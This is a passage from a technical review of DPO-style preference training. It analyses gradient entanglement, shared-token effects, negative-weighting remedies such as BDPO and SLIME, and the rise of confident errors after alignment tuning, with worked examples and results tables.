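chosen response: C · (‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

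negative: C · (⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²)

where C is the learning rate times β times the gradient weight. The gap changes by C · ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative. But the chosen response gains probability only if ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is below ‖g_w‖², and the negative loses probability only if it is below ‖g_l‖². Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement".

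Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so their inner product is 1.2. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes by −0.2C and that of the negative by −2.8C, so both become less probable while the gap grows by 2.6C. If the lengths were swapped, both would become more probable, which is a problem if the negative is unsafe. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities rose during a DPO run with Mistral 7B but fell during one with Llama 3 8B. Yuan and colleagues often found that the negative's gradient was longer, which makes it more likely that both probabilities fall.

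The two accounts largely agree. CHES has the form ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_w‖², with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients, so a positive score corresponds to the case where the condition for the chosen response's probability to rise fails. Xu and colleagues give the same condition as a limit of their theory of how the gap grows, because we can then infer little about the chosen response's own probability from a growing gap.

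#### Shared tokens

Suppose the chosen response and the negative differ in one word in the middle. Before that word, the push up on the chosen response and the push down on the negative cancel. At that word, the chosen response gains probability. After it, both responses contain the same tokens in nearly the same context, so their gradients are almost parallel. Yuan and colleagues assume that the model assigns these tokens a slightly lower probability in the negative. Less probable tokens have larger gradients, so the push down is stronger and the shared ending loses probability in both responses.

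They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answer was just "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen response gained probability. When both answers continued with the same words, the chosen response lost probability, and it lost more when the continuation was longer. The cosine similarity between the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses was well above zero at the identical tokens, sometimes close to 1, but below zero at the words "positive" and "negative".

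With the shared continuations, the probability of the chosen response fell even though the measured gradients met the theory's condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation, which only holds for small steps, is too loose. The theory therefore seems better at ranking pairs by how much harm they do than at predicting exactly where the harm starts.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen token must gain probability when only the last layer trains and the hidden embeddings stay fixed. In the "No" and "Never" experiments, one-token answers lost probability because the hidden embedding moved, so those experiments don't contradict the GPT-2 result. In a full training run, both the last layer and the hidden embeddings change, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

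### The weight on the negative

DPO pushes the two log-probabilities with equal strength, but a developer can change the ratio by multiplying the negative's score by a weight ω:

L = −log σ(β · (s(y_w) − ω · s(y_l)))

With ω = 1 this loss is DPO, and with ω = 0 it does not depend on the negative. Xu and colleagues write this weight as γ, but it is unrelated to the target margin. The chosen response gains probability if ω · ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is below ‖g_w‖², and the negative loses probability if ω · ‖g_l‖² is above ⟨g_w, g_l⟩. In the example with lengths 1 and 2, both conditions hold for ω between 0.30 and 0.83, a range that excludes DPO's weight of 1.

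Yuan and colleagues propose, among other methods, dividing each gradient by its own length. This amounts to setting ω = ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖, which is 0.5 here. When the inner product is positive, this value is the geometric mean of the two limits, so it always lies between them. However, the training code has to compute the two gradients separately to measure their lengths.

#### What happened when Xu and colleagues varied the weight

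Xu and colleagues trained on 11,600 examples from MATH with eight values of ω. They followed 50 hard training examples and measured how often the model gave the correct solution more probability than the incorrect one. They counted a "collapse" when a pair's gap rose above 100 and then fell back below it. The accuracies are averages over two or three seeds, but the collapse counts come from a single run.

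| ω | Accuracy | Range across seeds | Collapses among 50 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 66% | – | 1 |
| 0.25 | 91% | 90–91% | 47 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 96–99% | 9 |
| 0.6 | 91% | 83–100% | 34 |
| 0.7 | 91% | 87–96% | 45 |
| 0.75 | 87% | 81–92% | 42 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 88% | 43 |
| 1 | 89% | 82–98% | 4 |

Accuracy on held-out problems was 66.5% with no weight on the negative (ω = 0) and 99.5% with ω = 0.25, a difference large enough to trust. Xu and colleagues explain the plateau at 66% by noting that training on chosen responses alone lowers a negative's probability only because probabilities must add up to one. In their model with two responses, the rate at which the negative loses probability then shrinks with the square of that probability, whereas under DPO it shrinks only in proportion. The task also matters, since on the easier GSM8K problems the model reached 95% held-out accuracy without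 any weight on the negative.

The evidence for a dip between 0.6 and 0.8 is much weaker. With 50 examples, each one counts for two percentage points. DPO's range of 82% to 98% covers most of the other results, so two or three seeds can't show whether full weight is better or worse than 0.75. The range for 0.5 doesn't overlap with those for 0.75 and 0.8, which is some evidence for a moderate weight. On three other models, accuracy fell steadily with no recovery as ω rose from 0.25 to 1, for example from 98% to 83% on Mistral 7B. That also favours a lower weight than DPO's.

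Xu and colleagues attribute the dip to updates from hard pairs that pull down the gaps of easier ones. Their collapse counts don't support this well. The highest count, 47, occurred at ω = 0.25, where held-out accuracy was nearly perfect. On GSM8K, the same weight produced 44 collapses with 100% accuracy. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why performance sometimes recovers at full weight.

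This experiment also measures only how the model ranks two given solutions. It doesn't show how ω affects the chosen response's own probability or what the model writes.

### What do the remedies give up?

#### Bounding the negative's term

Bounded-DPO (BDPO), from Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, replaces the negative's probability in the loss with a mixture:

π_mix(y_l|x) = λ · π(y_l|x) + (1 − λ) · π_ref(y_l|x)

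The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, so after a certain point the loss can fall further only if the chosen response gains probability. The loss starts with its argument at zero. If the loss never rises after that, the chosen response must keep at least 1 − λ of its reference probability, or half at the recommended λ = 0.5. The proof covers a single pair, but with many pairs the average loss can fall while one pair's loss rises, so this minimum isn't guaranteed for every pair in an ordinary run.

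Differentiating the BDPO loss shows that it amounts to a weight on the negative that shrinks during training. With r for the negative's probability relative to the reference model,

ω = λr/(λr + 1 − λ)

With λ = 0.5, BDPO's weight on the negative's gradient starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 when the negative's score reaches −5. A long response reaches that score through a small change at each token, so BDPO soon stops pushing such a negative down, losing most of its signal, and almost exclusively raises the chosen response.

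Cho and colleagues also argue that DPO's updates become unstable as the negative's probability approaches zero, because the gradient with respect to that probability grows without limit. This argument seems weaker than the one about the floor, because training changes the model's parameters rather than the probability itself, and the gradient with respect to the log-probability never exceeds β in size.

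#### Adding a likelihood term

A more common remedy adds α times the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response to the loss. The push on the chosen response becomes β · σ(−βΔ) + α, while the push on the negative stays at β · σ(−βΔ). With β = 0.1 and α = 1, these are 1.05 and 0.05 at the start, so ω ≈ 0.05. The negative's share shrinks further as the gap grows, so at these settings the method is close to supervised fine-tuning.

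When Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the likelihood term pushed the chosen responses' probabilities toward 100% and moved the model far from the reference. So many passes exaggerate the effect, but the developer still has to find an α large enough to stop displacement and small enough to preserve the preference signal. In the refusal experiment, a likelihood term also prevented the drop, though filtering the data raised refusal rates more. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, losses on groups of responses failed without such a term.

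DPO-Positive (DPOP) is a milder version that adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it is under the reference model. The penalty stops this drop but does little to raise the probability above the reference level.

Cho and colleagues compared these methods on IFEval, after training on UltraFeedback, and on GSM8K, after training on a reasoning dataset.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
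| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO has the best score in each column, but each figure comes from one run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score has a standard error of up to about 2 points, and BDPO's lead over DPO on IFEval is no larger than that.

#### Protecting the negative's tokens

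SLIME, whose hinge term fades as the gap approaches its margin, also contains a likelihood term and a penalty that keeps the tokens of the negative from becoming too improbable. Afanasyev and Iov reason that a rejected response usually contains correct grammar and partly valid reasoning, which the model shouldn't unlearn. For a token t in the negative, the penalty is

0.1 · softplus(−log π(t) − 1.25)^2.5

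where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of max(0, z). With their settings, when the two responses have equal scores, the upward push from this penalty outweighs the hinge term's downward push for tokens below a probability of about 1.6%. The penalty doesn't distinguish between good tokens and mistakes. If a wrong digit makes a solution incorrect, SLIME protects that digit as well.

On Gemma 3 4B, SLIME scored 6.15 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.15 for DPO. Removing the likelihood term lowered SLIME's score to 5.21, and removing the penalty on improbable tokens lowered it to 5.74, so the likelihood term contributes more. SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench with all three models tested, but DPO did better on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.2 3B, at 11.1% against 9.7%. With Gemma, the SimPO baseline's Arena-Hard score fell from 7.6% before preference training to 0.7% after it. Afanasyev and Iov see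 this as evidence of unlearning, but they used the same fixed settings for every model, so poor tuning is another possible explanation. SLIME has seven settings to tune. All these results come from models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and one seed.

#### Weighting tokens

If shared tokens cause the entanglement, the loss could compare only the tokens that carry the preference. Yuan and colleagues outline such a method, Sparse Preference Optimization, which learns a mask over tokens and penalises masks that keep too many. In the sentiment example, an ideal mask would keep "positive" and "negative" and drop the rest. This leaves the loss at full strength on the tokens that matter, but the method has to find them. That is easy when one word changes and much harder when two essays differ in structure or tone, because no small set of tokens carries the preference.

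### Does the negative's role change during training?

The remedies so far mostly treat the push on the negative as a risk to limit. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised in 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied what this push contributes at different stages of training. They ran DPO to the end and recorded the final model's responses to held-out prompts. Then they went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether a small step that only pushed the positive up, or only pushed the negative down, would make those responses more or less probable.

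On prompts from UltraFeedback, the training dataset, pushing the chosen responses up moved the model toward its final responses, while pushing the negatives down had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from a different dataset, pushing up moved Pythia 2.8B toward its final responses early in training, and pushing down moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. The effect of pushing down changed similarly in Qwen3 1.7B.

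Moving away from the final responses isn't necessarily bad, since those responses may not be good. Wang and colleagues therefore removed each push at the stage when it worked against the final responses: the push down early in one run, and the push up late in another. Both changes lowered the win rate, and the researchers conclude that the opposing push is a useful restraint.

Their own method is hard to reconcile with this finding. It multiplies the push up by 2(1 − λ) and the push down by 2λ, and raises λ from 0 to 1 over a chosen part of the run. This weakens or removes the pushes whose removal did harm, yet the method beat plain DPO on AlpacaEval with every model they tested, over three seeds. Doubling the remaining push may compensate, or a gradual change may work where abrupt removal doesn't. A final stage that only pushes negatives down also seems risky given the experiments on displacement,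 and win rates on general instructions wouldn't necessarily show a problem like the drop in refusals.

### Can preference training make errors more confident?

Pushing a response down can also move probability toward the alternatives that were already most likely, as Ren and Sutherland showed in an analysis cited by Wang and colleagues. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a gradient step lowers the log-probability of the third. If the logits can move freely, a step of size 1 changes them by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9. The new probabilities are 71%, 26% and 3%, so the leading token gains probability whether or not it is correct.

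When both responses are one token long, DPO's upward push on the chosen response cancels this sharpening. But after two longer responses diverge, that push no longer acts in the negative's context, so the sharpening can occur there.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The base models made 38 to 104 such errors and the tuned models made 560 to 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. For Mistral 7B, 4% of the base model's confident answers were wrong, compared with 25% for the tuned version. The chat format explains only part of the increase. When three tuned models received the same bare prompts as the base models, they still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors.

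This comparison doesn't isolate preference optimisation, because instruction tuning also includes supervised fine-tuning and sometimes reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues conclude from successive checkpoints of one Llama 3.1 model that supervised fine-tuning makes the model less uncertain about which token to choose, and that preference training then widens the difference between the tokens' logits. They also call this difference a margin, but it is between competing tokens at one position, whereas the score gap is between two whole responses.

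Huang and colleagues' remedy caps the gap in DPO at a level that depends on the model's uncertainty. They designed the cap to take effect only in long runs, where DPO would otherwise keep widening the gap. In runs of several epochs with Mistral 7B, it reduced confident errors by up to 35.3%, or 850 answers, while scores on general reasoning tests held up. These figures imply about 2,400 confident errors with standard DPO and 1,560 with the cap. The base model made only 97 on the same questions, so most of the increase remained.
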